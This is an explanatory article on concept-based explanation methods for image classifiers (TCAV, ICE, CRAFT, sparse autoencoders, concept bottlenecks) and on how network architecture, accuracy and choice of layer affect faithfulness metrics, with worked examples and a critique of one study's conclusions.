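# How a classifier's architecture, accuracy and layers affect its concept-based explanations

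## What is a concept-based explanation, and where does the classifier enter it?

A concept-based explanation describes an image classifier's decision in terms of features that people can name, such as "striped texture", "wheel" or "beak". The classifier is a neural network that takes in an image's pixels and outputs a score for each class. In between, its many layers produce numbers that have no labels. A concept-based method finds patterns in those numbers, ties each pattern to something visible in the images, and estimates how much each pattern adds to a class's score.

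A heatmap, a more familiar kind of explanation, marks the pixels that most affected the score. It shows where the evidence lies but not what it is. *CRAFT* (2023), which introduced one of the methods described below, gives the example of a network that wrongly finds a shovel in a picture. The heatmap marks a region but doesn't show what in that region resembled a shovel.

The quality of a concept explanation depends on the method and may also depend on the network. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, call the influence of a network's structure and accuracy underexplored. To see how a network could improve or worsen its explanations, we need to know how the methods use the network.

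### Backbone and head

Every concept method cuts the network in two at some layer. The part before the cut, the backbone g, turns an image x into a list of numbers h = g(x), called the activations. The part after the cut, the head f, turns the activations into class scores, so the whole classifier is f(g(x)). The raw score for a class is its logit. A last step turns logits into probabilities, but most concept methods leave it out. This notation follows *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025). Other papers call the two parts the extractor and the classifier, or the bottom and top of the network.

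A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small learned filters across the picture and records how strongly each position matches each filter. A layer's activations form a stack of grids, one grid (a channel) per filter. Each grid position has a vector with one entry per channel.

A concept could correspond to a single channel, or unit, but more often it corresponds to a combination of them. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) cites earlier work in which a weighted mix of filters represented a concept better than any single filter did. Most methods therefore treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The vector along that direction is called the concept vector, or concept activation vector (CAV). A full explanation of a class consists of a set of concept vectors and a concept importance for each one, which is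 a number that measures how much the concept counts towards the class score.

All of this assumes that concepts and activations are roughly linearly related. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) finds this assumption in both the older mathematics of dictionary learning and most current methods. A given network may not satisfy it.

### Concept vectors from labelled examples: TCAV

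*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the oldest method discussed here. The user chooses a concept, such as stripes, and collects pictures of striped things (some of the paper's experiments used only 30, from a search engine) and a second set of random pictures. The backbone turns both sets into activations, and a linear classifier learns to separate them. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary it learns.

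The classifier's head determines how important a concept is to a class. For a picture of a zebra, TCAV tests whether the zebra logit rises or falls when the activations move a tiny step along the stripe vector. The test uses the directional derivative ∇f(h) · v, where f(h) is the zebra logit the head computes from the activations h, and v is the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive.

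Any two sets of pictures will yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Lee and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on activations may also detect a correlation in them that the network never uses. The derivative guards against this error because it measures how the logit changes along the concept's vector, and the logit may not change even if the vector is clean.

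TCAV works at any layer and needs no retraining. Its weakness is that somebody has to think of the concept first.

### Concept vectors by factorization: ICE and CRAFT

Concept extraction does not need labels. It collects the activations for many pictures in a table A, with a row for each picture or part of a picture, and finds a small set of vectors that can be combined to approximate every row. This gives A ≈ UVᵀ, where V holds the concept vectors and U holds the amount of each concept in each row.

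Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) adds the rule that no entry of U or V can be negative. Concepts can then only add to one another, never cancel, so they tend to be parts, such as an ear, a muzzle or a patch of fur. Because of this rule, NMF needs non-negative activations. Many networks produce these because they use ReLU, an operation that replaces every negative number with zero.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, apply NMF directly to the grid of activations. Each row of the table is one grid position in one picture, so their method, ICE, gives the amount of a concept at each position and thus a map of where it occurs. ICE measures importance with an averaged derivative, much as TCAV does. Averaging the derivative is unnecessary if the head only averages each channel over the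 grid and then applies one layer of weights W, because the importance of the concept vectors is then exactly their product with W, which is the same for every picture.

CRAFT takes random crops of the pictures, enlarges them to full size and runs them through the backbone. It averages each channel over the grid before factorizing, so each row of the matrix represents one crop. It selects pictures by predicted class rather than true label, because the aim is to explain the network, including its mistakes. It can also repeat the procedure at earlier layers to split a concept into finer ones. The CRAFT paper objects that ICE treats grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as different concepts. This seems to conflict with ICE's own description, in which all positions share one set of concept vectors.

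The two methods differ more in how they assign importance. *CRAFT* argues that derivatives become noisier the farther the chosen layer is from the output. Instead of using them, it multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the head on them, and measures the share of the variation in the logit that is due to each concept. This share, known in sensitivity analysis as the total Sobol index, includes effects that a concept has only in combination with others.

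Users of ICE and CRAFT set the number of concepts per class, usually 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja call these settings arbitrary.

### Concept vectors from a sparse autoencoder

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main extraction methods all solve the same problem, A ≈ UVᵀ, under different constraints. Clustering, the basis of the early method ACE, assigns each row of A a single concept. Principal component analysis requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to each other. NMF forbids negative numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits how many concepts can be active at once.

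An SAE is a small network trained on the classifier's activations. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies an activation vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear step that sets most of the results to zero. The remaining values are the concept amounts. The second half, the decoder, multiplies these amounts by a learned dictionary of concept vectors and adds up the products. Training adjusts both halves until the sum comes close to the original activation. To make the amounts sparse, some versions penalize their total and others keep only the K largest.

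SAEs differ from NMF in ways that matter when the classifier changes. An SAE's dictionary usually has more vectors than there are channels, and it serves all classes, whereas ICE and CRAFT fit a separate set of vectors for each class. The concept amounts cannot be negative but the dictionary entries can, so the method also works on networks without a final ReLU. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with two variants of NMF that accept negative activations, on four large vision networks. At equal sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the activations with less error.

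They also found that the dictionaries are unstable. They trained the same SAE twice on the same activations of DINOv2, a general-purpose network pretrained on a very large dataset, and changed only the random seed. After the entries of the two dictionaries were matched as closely as possible, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5. They interpret this, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts recur and half are new. It could equally mean that every concept is rotated by 60 degrees. Either way, a difference between the SAE concepts of two classifiers means little until one knows how much two runs on a single classifier differ. They make the dictionaries as stable as those from the older methods by requiring each entry to be a weighted average of real activations.

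An SAE has no importance measure of its own, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that none of the extraction methods needs one. Once the activations are expressed as a sum of concepts, any technique that scores a network's inputs can score the concepts by treating their amounts as the inputs to the head.

### Networks trained to predict through concepts

The methods so far explain a network that already exists. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead build the concepts into the network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match a human label for that concept. The later layers receive only those units. In their bird classifier, 112 units stand for attributes such as wing color and beak shape, and a single layer of weights turns them into scores for 200 species. These weights are the concepts' importances, so the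 importances don't have to be estimated separately. A user can also change a unit's value, for example to indicate that a wing is not black, and see how the prediction changes.

The two halves of a concept bottleneck model can be trained separately, one after the other, or jointly, with a setting that trades accuracy on the concepts against accuracy on the task. Labelling the concepts takes the most work, and later versions avoid it. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), for example, describes a model that takes its list of concepts from the language model GPT-3 and matches them to pictures using CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space. Kumar and Ahuja distinguish bottleneck models from explanation methods because a bottleneck model replaces the original classifier instead of describing it.

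### A worked example

Suppose the backbone has three channels and outputs h = (4, 2, 1) for a picture, and the concept vectors are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two times the first vector plus one times the second equals h, so the concept amounts are 2 and 1.

If the head is a single layer with weights (1, 0, −1) for the class in question, the logit is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = 3. We can also compute the logit concept by concept. One unit of the first concept adds 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 to the logit, and one unit of the second adds −1. Multiplying these values by the amounts of each concept gives contributions of 4 and −1, which also add up to 3. In the explanation, the first concept counts strongly toward the class and the second counts slightly against it.

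The importance measures capture different properties of these numbers. With a head this simple, the directional derivative is the same for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second, regardless of the numbers' sizes. The Sobol indices, which reflect the sizes but not the signs, are 16/17 and 1/17, or about 0.94 and 0.06.

Real activations rarely fit the concepts exactly. If h were (4, 3, 1), the best fit would use 2.2 of the first concept and 1 of the second, and rebuild (4.4, 2.2, 1). The head would still give 3 for the true activations, but the concepts would account for 3.4. The difference of −0.4 comes from the leftover part of the activation, which the concepts don't describe. Zhang and colleagues include this leftover as an explicit term in their equations. Measuring faithfulness is the problem of how to judge an explanation with an error like this.

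### Four architectures

Studies of this question mostly use networks from four families. The relevant differences between them are in the activations they produce at the last point where the network is split and in the head that follows.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers with small 3 × 3 filters. A ReLU follows each layer, and five pooling steps each halve the grid's width and height. For a standard-size image, the result is a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels, and all its values are non-negative. The large head has three fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, with a ReLU after each of the first two. VGG16 has 16 layers with weights.

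He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that plain stacks of layers get worse when they get deeper. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, a 34-layer stack had an error of 28.5 percent, against 27.9 percent for 18 layers. ResNet adds a shortcut around each block of layers. The block computes a correction F(x), and the shortcut adds the block's input x, so the output is F(x) + x. With shortcuts, the error at 34 layers fell to 25.0 percent. A ReLU follows each addition, so the activations at the end of a block are non-negative. ResNet-50 ends in a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels. Its head averages each channel over the grid, which is called global average pooling, and then applies one layer of weights. *Network In Network* (2013) had proposed this pooling to replace large fully connected layers. This kind of head is the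 special case in which ICE's importances are exact.

ConvNeXt is a ResNet redesigned to resemble a transformer, the design behind language models. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, changed one thing at a time. They cut the picture into 4 × 4 patches at the start, enlarged the filters to 7 × 7, and applied each filter to a single channel. They also replaced ReLU with a smoother function, GELU, and used only one per block, between two layers of weights. No ReLU follows the addition at the end of a block, so the final activations can be negative. The smallest version, ConvNeXt-Tiny, has 768 channels in its last stage, according to *EmoNeXt* (2025), which adapts the network to read facial expressions.

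*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, or ViT, which divides a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model does with words. It has no sliding filters after its first step. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each patch draw on all the others, so the vector at one position may hold information from anywhere in the picture. In a convolutional network, the area of the picture that can affect each position's vector grows gradually, layer by layer. ViT activations also take negative values, so Kumar and Ahuja could not run ICE or CRAFT on their ViT.

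### Where the classifier can matter

A method can recover only what the backbone computes. If a network distinguishes two birds by background color, factorizing its activations won't produce a good concept of beak shape. Koh and colleagues tested this with the 112 bird attributes. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of an ordinary network got 9.3 percent of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 percent for networks trained to predict the attributes. What a backbone learns depends on its training as well as its design. Liu and colleagues raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 percent with a modern training recipe, before changing its architecture. Comparing an old ResNet with a new ConvNeXt is therefore partly a comparison of training recipes, unless someone trains both the same way, as Göller and colleagues did.

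Two networks can also represent the same information differently. One may represent each concept close to its own direction, while another uses overlapping directions for several concepts or spreads them over positive and negative values. Fel and colleagues applied the same NMF method to three networks, using the same ten classes and the same number of pictures. The relative error in reconstructing the activations was 0.57 for ResNet-50, 0.63 for EfficientNetV2 and 0.75 for MobileNetV2. The comparison does not isolate which property of the networks caused the difference, and a lower error does not by itself mean clearer concepts or a more accurate account of the decision.

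A concept's contribution also depends on how the head uses the activations. Fel, Boutin and colleagues note that in a picture of a St Bernard, a grass concept may be needed to rebuild the activations but be irrelevant to the class. In the worked example, changing the head weights to (−1, 2, 1) reduces the first concept's contribution from 4 to 0, although h and both concept vectors stay the same. If the head has only one layer of weights, a given amount of a concept has the same effect on the score in every picture, whereas with VGG's three layers the effect depends on what else is present. VGG's head also takes in all 49 grid positions separately, so the average amount of a concept over the grid does not determine its effect on the score. Göller and colleagues split all three of their networks after the last convolutional layer, a uniform rule that leaves a much more complicated head on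 VGG16 than on ResNet50.

Moving the cut changes both the backbone and the head. With an earlier cut, the backbone extracts only edges and textures, and the head contains all the remaining layers, including their non-linear steps. Zhang and colleagues chose the last layer because its features are closer to whole objects and parts, and because the head after it is simple enough to calculate importances exactly. The user chooses the layer, but the features found there depend on the network.

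## How is the quality of a concept explanation measured, and can scores be compared between classifiers?

One measure of faithfulness is the gap between the logit that the concepts account for and the classifier's actual logit, which were 3.4 and 3 in the worked example above. Other measures compare activations instead of scores, or remove concepts and record how far the score falls. These measures can disagree about the same explanation. None of them measures whether people can tell what a concept is, which requires experiments with people.

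### Reconstruction is not faithfulness

*CRAFT* chooses its concept vectors by minimizing the activation reconstruction error, ½‖A − UVᵀ‖². This formula doesn't include the class score, so a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small error in the score.

Suppose a layer has two channels and outputs h = (10, 1), and the head's weights for a class are w = (0, 1), so the logit is 1. An explanation with the single concept vector (1, 0) reconstructs the activation as ĥ = (10, 0), which keeps about 99 percent of the squared length but gives a logit of 0. Using (0, 1) as the concept vector instead would give the correct logit while keeping only about 1 percent of the squared length.

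If the head has one layer of weights, there is a limit to the damage:

|w · (h − ĥ)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h − ĥ‖

The left side is the error in the logit, and the right side is the length of the weight vector times the length of the activation error. Both sides equal 1 in the example, so the bound can't be tightened in general.

The bound guarantees little at the errors that occur in practice. Apart from a constant, the logit is ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the activation. If the relative activation error is larger than cos θ, the bound doesn't rule out losing the entire logit. The relative error of 0.57 that Fel and colleagues measured for NMF on ResNet-50 is below cos θ only if w and h are within about 55 degrees of each other. For a head with several layers, such as VGG16's, the fastest rate at which the head's output can change replaces ‖w‖ and may be much larger.

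In *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) checked whether the head's weights and the concept vectors point in the same direction in a real ResNet-50. NMF's concept vectors have no negative entries, but at least 49 percent of the head's weights were negative in every class. Negative weights let the classifier count evidence against a class, and a method that factorizes only pictures of that class is ill-suited to finding such evidence.

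*FACE* (2025) offers one remedy by adding a term to the NMF objective that penalizes differences between the class probabilities the head computes from the original activations and those it computes from the reconstructed ones. The parameter λ sets the weight of this term relative to reconstruction error.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes concepts in decreasing order of importance and records the class score after each removal. Fel and colleagues remove a concept by setting its amount to zero, rebuilding the activation from the remaining concepts and running the head on the result. If the explanation ranks the concepts well, the score falls quickly.

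The resulting curve can be summarized by the area under it, which is the average score along the curve (lower is better), or by the area over it, which is the average drop from the starting score (higher is better). Göller and colleagues use the area over the curve and call it MoRF AoC, for "most relevant first, area over the curve".

In the earlier worked example, two concepts contributed 4 and −1 to a logit of 3. Removing the first concept and then the second gives scores of 3, −1 and 0, so the average drop is 2.33. Removing them in the wrong order gives scores of 3, 4 and 0, so the average drop is 0.67. Both orders use the same concept vectors, so the difference comes only from the ranking.

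Fel and colleagues proved that when the head is a single layer of weights, ranking concepts by their contribution to the logit gives the best possible deletion score for those concepts. Four importance methods achieve this, including removing each concept and measuring how much the logit drops. The theorem holds for any set of concept vectors, even meaningless ones, so an optimal deletion score at the last layer shows that the concepts are ranked correctly by importance, but not that they are good.

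A related test removes concepts at random and correlates the change in the output with the importance of the removed concepts. Fel and colleagues call their version μFidelity, and Göller and colleagues use a similar measure called Faithfulness Correlation.

Remove and retrain (ROAR) retrains the model after each removal so that it can adapt to the missing information. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) points out two problems with using ROAR for heatmaps. It judges each explanation method on different retrained networks, and the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class. When ROAR is applied to concepts, the retrained model can also switch to another concept that carries the same information. A small loss of accuracy may therefore mean that the removed concept was redundant, even if the original classifier relied on it.

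### Surrogate measures

A surrogate turns an explanation back into class scores without removing anything. The simplest surrogate rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the classifier's own head on them. Zhang and colleagues used it to evaluate ICE, with two scores. One is the share of pictures for which the surrogate and the classifier predict the same class. The other is the relative error in the logit,

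Σ |F(x) − F̂(x)| / Σ |F(x)|

where F(x) is the classifier's logit for picture x, F̂(x) is the surrogate's, and both sums run over all the pictures. Kumar and Ahuja, who call this measure ICE-Eval, write it as an average of the relative errors of single pictures. The two forms can differ a lot. For two pictures with logits of 10 and 0.1 and errors of 1 and 0.1, the ratio of sums is 0.11 and the average of ratios is 0.55.

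Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ConceptSHAP and its completeness score, which measures how much of the classifier's accuracy survives if only the concepts are known. At each grid position they take the inner product of the activation with each concept vector, set small values to zero and normalize the result. A small network m then learns to map these concept scores s(x) back to activations for the head f. The completeness score is

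η = (max over m of acc[f(m(s(x)))] − a) / (acc[f(g(x))] − a)

where acc is accuracy on the true labels and a is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than chance, and 1 means that they preserve the classifier's full accuracy. Because the formula uses the true labels, it doesn't check whether the surrogate makes the same mistakes as the classifier.

Completeness is measured for a set of concepts as a whole, not for each one separately. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no features are present. If the explanation leaves out one feature, the others predict the output no better than chance, and completeness drops from 1 to 0.

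Kumar and colleagues object that these surrogates ignore the importances that the explanation assigns, and that a learned map like m adds parameters that aren't part of the explanation. Their alternative is Surrogate Faithfulness, which Kumar and Ahuja shorten to SURF. It computes the logit of class c directly from the explanation:

ŷ_c = Σ_j Σ_k α_{c,k} (h_j · v_{c,k}) s_{c,k,j}

Here h_j is the activation at grid position j, v_{c,k} is the k-th concept vector for the class, scaled to length 1, and α_{c,k} is the concept's importance. s_{c,k,j} is the concept's weight at position j, and these weights sum to 1 over the grid. If a method doesn't provide weights by position, every position gets equal weight and the formula reduces to Σ_k α_{c,k} (h̄ · v_{c,k}), where h̄ is the average activation over the grid.

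SURF compares the surrogate's logits with the classifier's in two ways. The logit error is the average of |y_c − ŷ_c| over all classes and pictures. The probability error is the average over pictures of ½ Σ_c |p_c − p̂_c|, where p_c and p̂_c are the probabilities computed from the two sets of logits. It ranges from 0 to 1, and 0.2 means that, on average, a fifth of the surrogate's probability would have to move to other classes to match the classifier's.

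The two errors measure different faults. Adding 5 to every logit of a picture gives a logit error of 5 and a probability error of 0, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Of the seven methods Kumar and colleagues ran unmodified on a ResNet-50, clustering had the lowest probability error (0.12) but the second-highest logit error (107).

As a sanity check, three surrogates received a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the classifier's last layer. The classifier was a ResNet-50 without its pooling step, fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals.

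| Surrogate | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.221 | 0.070 | 96.6% | 0.5 million |
| Two-layer network | 4.162 | 0.067 | 95.8% | 3.5 million |
| SURF | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

SURF's score is perfect because, with these values, its formula is the same as the last layer. The other two rows are more informative because they show that the error measured with a learned surrogate can come from the surrogate's own training, and that most of this error doesn't show up in the share of matching top classes.

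Learned surrogates can also overrate an explanation. If an explanation has as many linearly independent concept vectors as the layer has channels, their inner products with an activation determine that activation exactly, even if the vectors are random. A flexible enough map could then recover all of the classifier's predictions from meaningless concepts.

SURF is also biased, because it uses inner products where ICE and CRAFT use concept amounts. Take h = (2, 1), head weights (1, 0), and the concept vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two vectors add up to h exactly, and each contributes 1 to the logit of 2. But because they overlap, h has a large inner product with both. If each importance is the effect of one unit of its scaled vector, SURF's formula counts the overlap twice and gives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 instead of 2, so an exact explanation is scored as having an error. NMF vectors can't have negative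 entries, so they tend to overlap like this.

The scale of the importances also affects the error. ICE's logit error in the ResNet-50 test was 359, but it fell to 0.81 when Kumar and colleagues kept its concept vectors and relearned only the importances. They acknowledge that methods designed for other goals may do badly with their surrogate without modification. The surrogate also suits only the last layer, where the logits are linear in the activations.

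### The dispute over deletion

Kumar and colleagues argue against deletion tests altogether, first because nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. If the activation is rebuilt without the concept's vector, the other vectors may still point partly in the same direction. Removing everything along that direction also damages the concepts that overlap with it. They tried several deletion rules on a picture of a face, with 12 concepts each from clustering, PCA and NMF. For all three methods, the area under the curve depended strongly on the rule. With only one picture, the experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it usually is.

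Broader evidence comes from heatmaps, where deletion means replacing pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 heatmap methods on one ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The methods' ranking changed with the replacement value. They proved that the choice of replacement matters even in a linear model. Setting pixel i to zero removes w_i x_i from the output, so the best ranking of pixels uses the product of weight and pixel value. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by w_i times the noise, so the best ranking uses the weight alone.

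The second objection is that deletion produces activations the head would never receive from a real picture, so its response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behavior. Kumar and colleagues ran a detector for unusual activations at a middle layer of ResNet-50 while removing ten concepts one by one. With NMF, the share flagged rose sharply after the seventh removal. With PCA, none were flagged, but PCA adds the average activation back each time, so some of the deleted information may have remained. Picard and colleagues found the same trade-off in pixels, where the replacements that removed more information also produced stranger pictures.

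Kumar and colleagues concede that this second objection is much weaker at the last layer. A head with a single layer of weights applies the same linear rule to every activation, however unusual.

Deletion can also expose an error that a surrogate misses. Suppose two concepts, grass and dog, always occur in equal amounts, and the head uses only dog. An explanation that gives all the importance to grass still reproduces every logit, so its surrogate error is zero. Removing grass leaves the logit unchanged, which reveals the mistake. A surrogate could reveal it only on pictures where the two concepts occur in different amounts. Kumar and colleagues tested explanations on unfamiliar pictures by taking ones fitted to Caltech-101, with relearned importances and positions, and applying them to small gray images of clothing. The best earlier method on these images matched the classifier's top class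 76 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the best earlier method on Caltech-101.

Both kinds of test are therefore worth running at the last layer, with more than one deletion rule. The choice is harder at earlier layers, because SURF no longer applies and the concern about unusual activations is strongest there.

### Random weights, small changes and complexity

Göller and colleagues also use three kinds of measure that don't test whether an explanation accounts for the class score.

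A weight-randomization test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. If they are still similar, the explanation probably depends more on the picture than on what the network learned. Göller and colleagues report three versions, MPRT, eMPRT and sMPRT, and treat lower values as better. They call the property being tested "correctness", a word Hesse and colleagues use for faithfulness. An explanation can pass the test because it depends on the weights and still misstate how the classifier uses them.

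Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the picture changes slightly, either on average or in the worst case. Low values usually count as good, but an explanation that never changed would have a sensitivity of zero. If a small change to the picture changes the class score a lot, a faithful explanation should change too. For CRAFT, Göller and colleagues measure sensitivity on a single map that combines the heatmaps of many concepts, and they attribute the low values to the smoothing this causes.

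Complexity measures how many features or concepts an explanation needs. When the user fixes the number of concepts in advance, as with ICE and CRAFT, complexity can reflect little more than how evenly importance is spread among them.

### Comparing one classifier with another

All these measures were designed mainly to compare explanation methods on one network. Comparing networks is harder, because a score can change even when the explanation is no better or worse.

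The most obvious cause is the scale of the logits. Suppose a classifier gives two classes the logits (2, 0) and its surrogate gives (1, 0). A second classifier has logits five times as large, (10, 0), and its surrogate gives (5, 0). Each surrogate picks the same class as its classifier and recovers half of the difference between the logits.

| | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.5 | 0.150 |
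| Second classifier | 2.5 | 0.007 |

The second explanation is five times worse by logit error but over twenty times better by probability error. Kumar and colleagues report both errors partly because logit scales vary so much between models, but the table shows that this doesn't remove the problem. Dividing the logit error by the spread of the classifier's own logits would remove the effect of scale here.

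Deletion scores have the same weakness. Multiplying the head's weights by ten multiplies the area over a logit curve by ten. Probabilities have a fixed range, but the score then depends on the model's confidence, because a class that starts at 0.95 can fall much further than one that starts at 0.30. Hesse and colleagues conclude that step-by-step deletion isn't suited to comparing models, since a change in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) can alter the score by itself.

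Researchers compare scores between classifiers anyway. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ranks networks that detect defects in semiconductor wafers by the area under the deletion curve for their heatmaps, where lower is better. A small vision transformer had the best deletion score, 0.211, and the lowest classification score (macro-F1), 0.747. DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the worst deletion score, 0.525, and the highest classification score, 0.853. The paper presents this as evidence that faithfulness and accuracy are separate properties. Low confidence could also produce a low area under the curve, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the transformer also did best in the reverse test, where adding important pixels should raise the network's confidence quickly. The transformer's heatmaps came from Rollout, a method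 that relies on attention, so the ranking compares combinations of network and heatmap method rather than networks alone.

The completeness score corrects for the classifier's accuracy, but it becomes unstable for weak classifiers. With 80 classes, random guessing is right 1.25 percent of the time. If the surrogate's accuracy then rises by one percentage point, completeness rises by 0.013 for a classifier with 80 percent accuracy, but by 0.114 for one with 10 percent accuracy.

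The number of concepts is another source of unfairness. Zhang and colleagues found that faithfulness improved when they increased the number of concepts from 5 to 50 on the same network. CRAFT usually uses 25 concepts, which is 4.9 percent of the number of final channels in VGG16, 3.3 percent in ConvNeXt-Tiny and 1.2 percent in ResNet-50. If many channels carry the same information, these percentages overstate the disadvantage of networks with more channels, so using the same percentage for every network wouldn't make the comparison fair either. Plotting each network's score against the number of concepts and comparing whole curves would be safer.

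Hesse and colleagues offer a partial solution for heatmaps. They delete one patch of the picture at a time and compute the rank correlation between the drop in the logit and the patch's importance in the heatmap. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the order of the drops, so it doesn't change the score. Before the test, they fine-tune the network with a random patch removed from half of the training pictures, so that pictures with missing patches resemble its training data. This barely affected accuracy on intact pictures, which went from 76.1 to 76.9 percent for ResNet-50 and from 71.6 to 72.1 percent for VGG16.

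The same idea applies to concepts, and μFidelity comes close to it. But as a rank correlation, μFidelity ignores the part of the logit that the concepts leave out, so it can't replace a surrogate error. Surrogate errors can be compared between networks by dividing each one by the error that random concept vectors give on the same network. If random vectors give an error of 0.9 on one network and 0.5 on another, and the real concepts give 0.45 and 0.25, the concepts have halved the error on both, although the raw errors suggest that the second explanation is much better.

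## Do concept explanations become more faithful as a classifier becomes more accurate?

Göller and colleagues tested this most directly, and the answer depended on both the network and the metric. As accuracy rose, CRAFT's deletion scores improved for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny but not for VGG16. Another measure of faithfulness showed no consistent trend for any of the three. The improvement in deletion scores may not mean that the explanations became more faithful, because a network that has trained for longer usually gives its chosen class a higher score, so deletion can lower that score further.

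### Ninety classifiers from nine training runs

Göller and colleagues drew ten non-overlapping subsets of 80 classes from ImageNet, each with 104,000 training pictures and 4,000 test pictures. They trained all three networks from scratch on each subset for 200 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. They picked three subsets on which accuracy covered a wide range, and took 10 checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) for each network on each of these subsets. This gave 90 classifiers with accuracies from about 10 to 80 percent.

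They applied CRAFT and Grad-CAM to each classifier at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the regions that most support a class. The CRAFT results were as follows.

| Metric | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (MoRF AoC, higher is better) | Rises with accuracy | Rises with accuracy | Low and flat |
| Remove and retrain (ROAR AoC, higher is better) | Rises with accuracy | Rises with accuracy | Low and flat |
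| Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | No consistent trend | No consistent trend | No consistent trend |
| Weight randomization (sMPRT, lower is better) | Worsens with accuracy | Worsens with accuracy, but best on average | No clear trend |
| Sensitivity (lower is usually better) | Intermediate | Grows most, and highest at high accuracy | Lowest and almost constant |
| Complexity (lower is better) | Very high, almost constant | Very high, almost constant | Very high, almost constant |

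The weight-randomization result is evidence against the idea that explanations improve steadily. Replacing the learned weights with random ones changed CRAFT's explanations less in the more accurate ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt checkpoints than in the early ones. ConvNeXt's advantage on this test was largest early in training, when it was least accurate. The growth in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because the classifier's output may also have become more responsive to small changes in the picture.

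The ninety classifiers also provide less evidence than ninety independently trained ones would, because they come from nine training runs, and the ten checkpoints of each run share their starting weights and training pictures. A trend therefore has at most three independent repetitions per architecture. The ConvNeXt results are more uncertain still, because CRAFT's factorization needs non-negative activations and ConvNeXt's final activations can be negative. Göller and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this.

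### The paper's summary doesn't match its CRAFT results

Göller and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are less sensitive than VGG16 and more "correct", meaning that their explanations depend more on the learned weights. The sensitivity claim fits the Grad-CAM results, where VGG16 had by far the highest sensitivity, but with CRAFT the order was reversed.

Neither method's results show the abstract's further claim, that the two newer networks become less sensitive as training progresses. Grad-CAM's sensitivity rose strongly with accuracy for ResNet-50 and slightly for ConvNeXt late in training.

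The claim about correctness can't be based on the Grad-CAM results, because the randomization scores were all zero or near zero, and Göller and colleagues consider those tests unsuitable for Grad-CAM. With CRAFT, ConvNeXt had the best average score, but the researchers group ResNet-50 with VGG16 as poorer. The CRAFT scores for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt also got worse as the networks became more accurate, although in their introduction, the researchers list correctness among the things that improve with training.

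### Why a confident classifier gets a higher deletion score

A simple case shows what can raise a deletion score. Suppose the head is a single layer of weights, N concepts account for the whole logit L, and concept k contributes the share p_k of it. If we remove the concepts in order, the average drop over the N removals is

L × (1/N) Σ_i (p_1 + … + p_i)

where i runs from 1 to N. The score is therefore the logit times a factor that depends on how the shares are spread and on whether the ranking is right.

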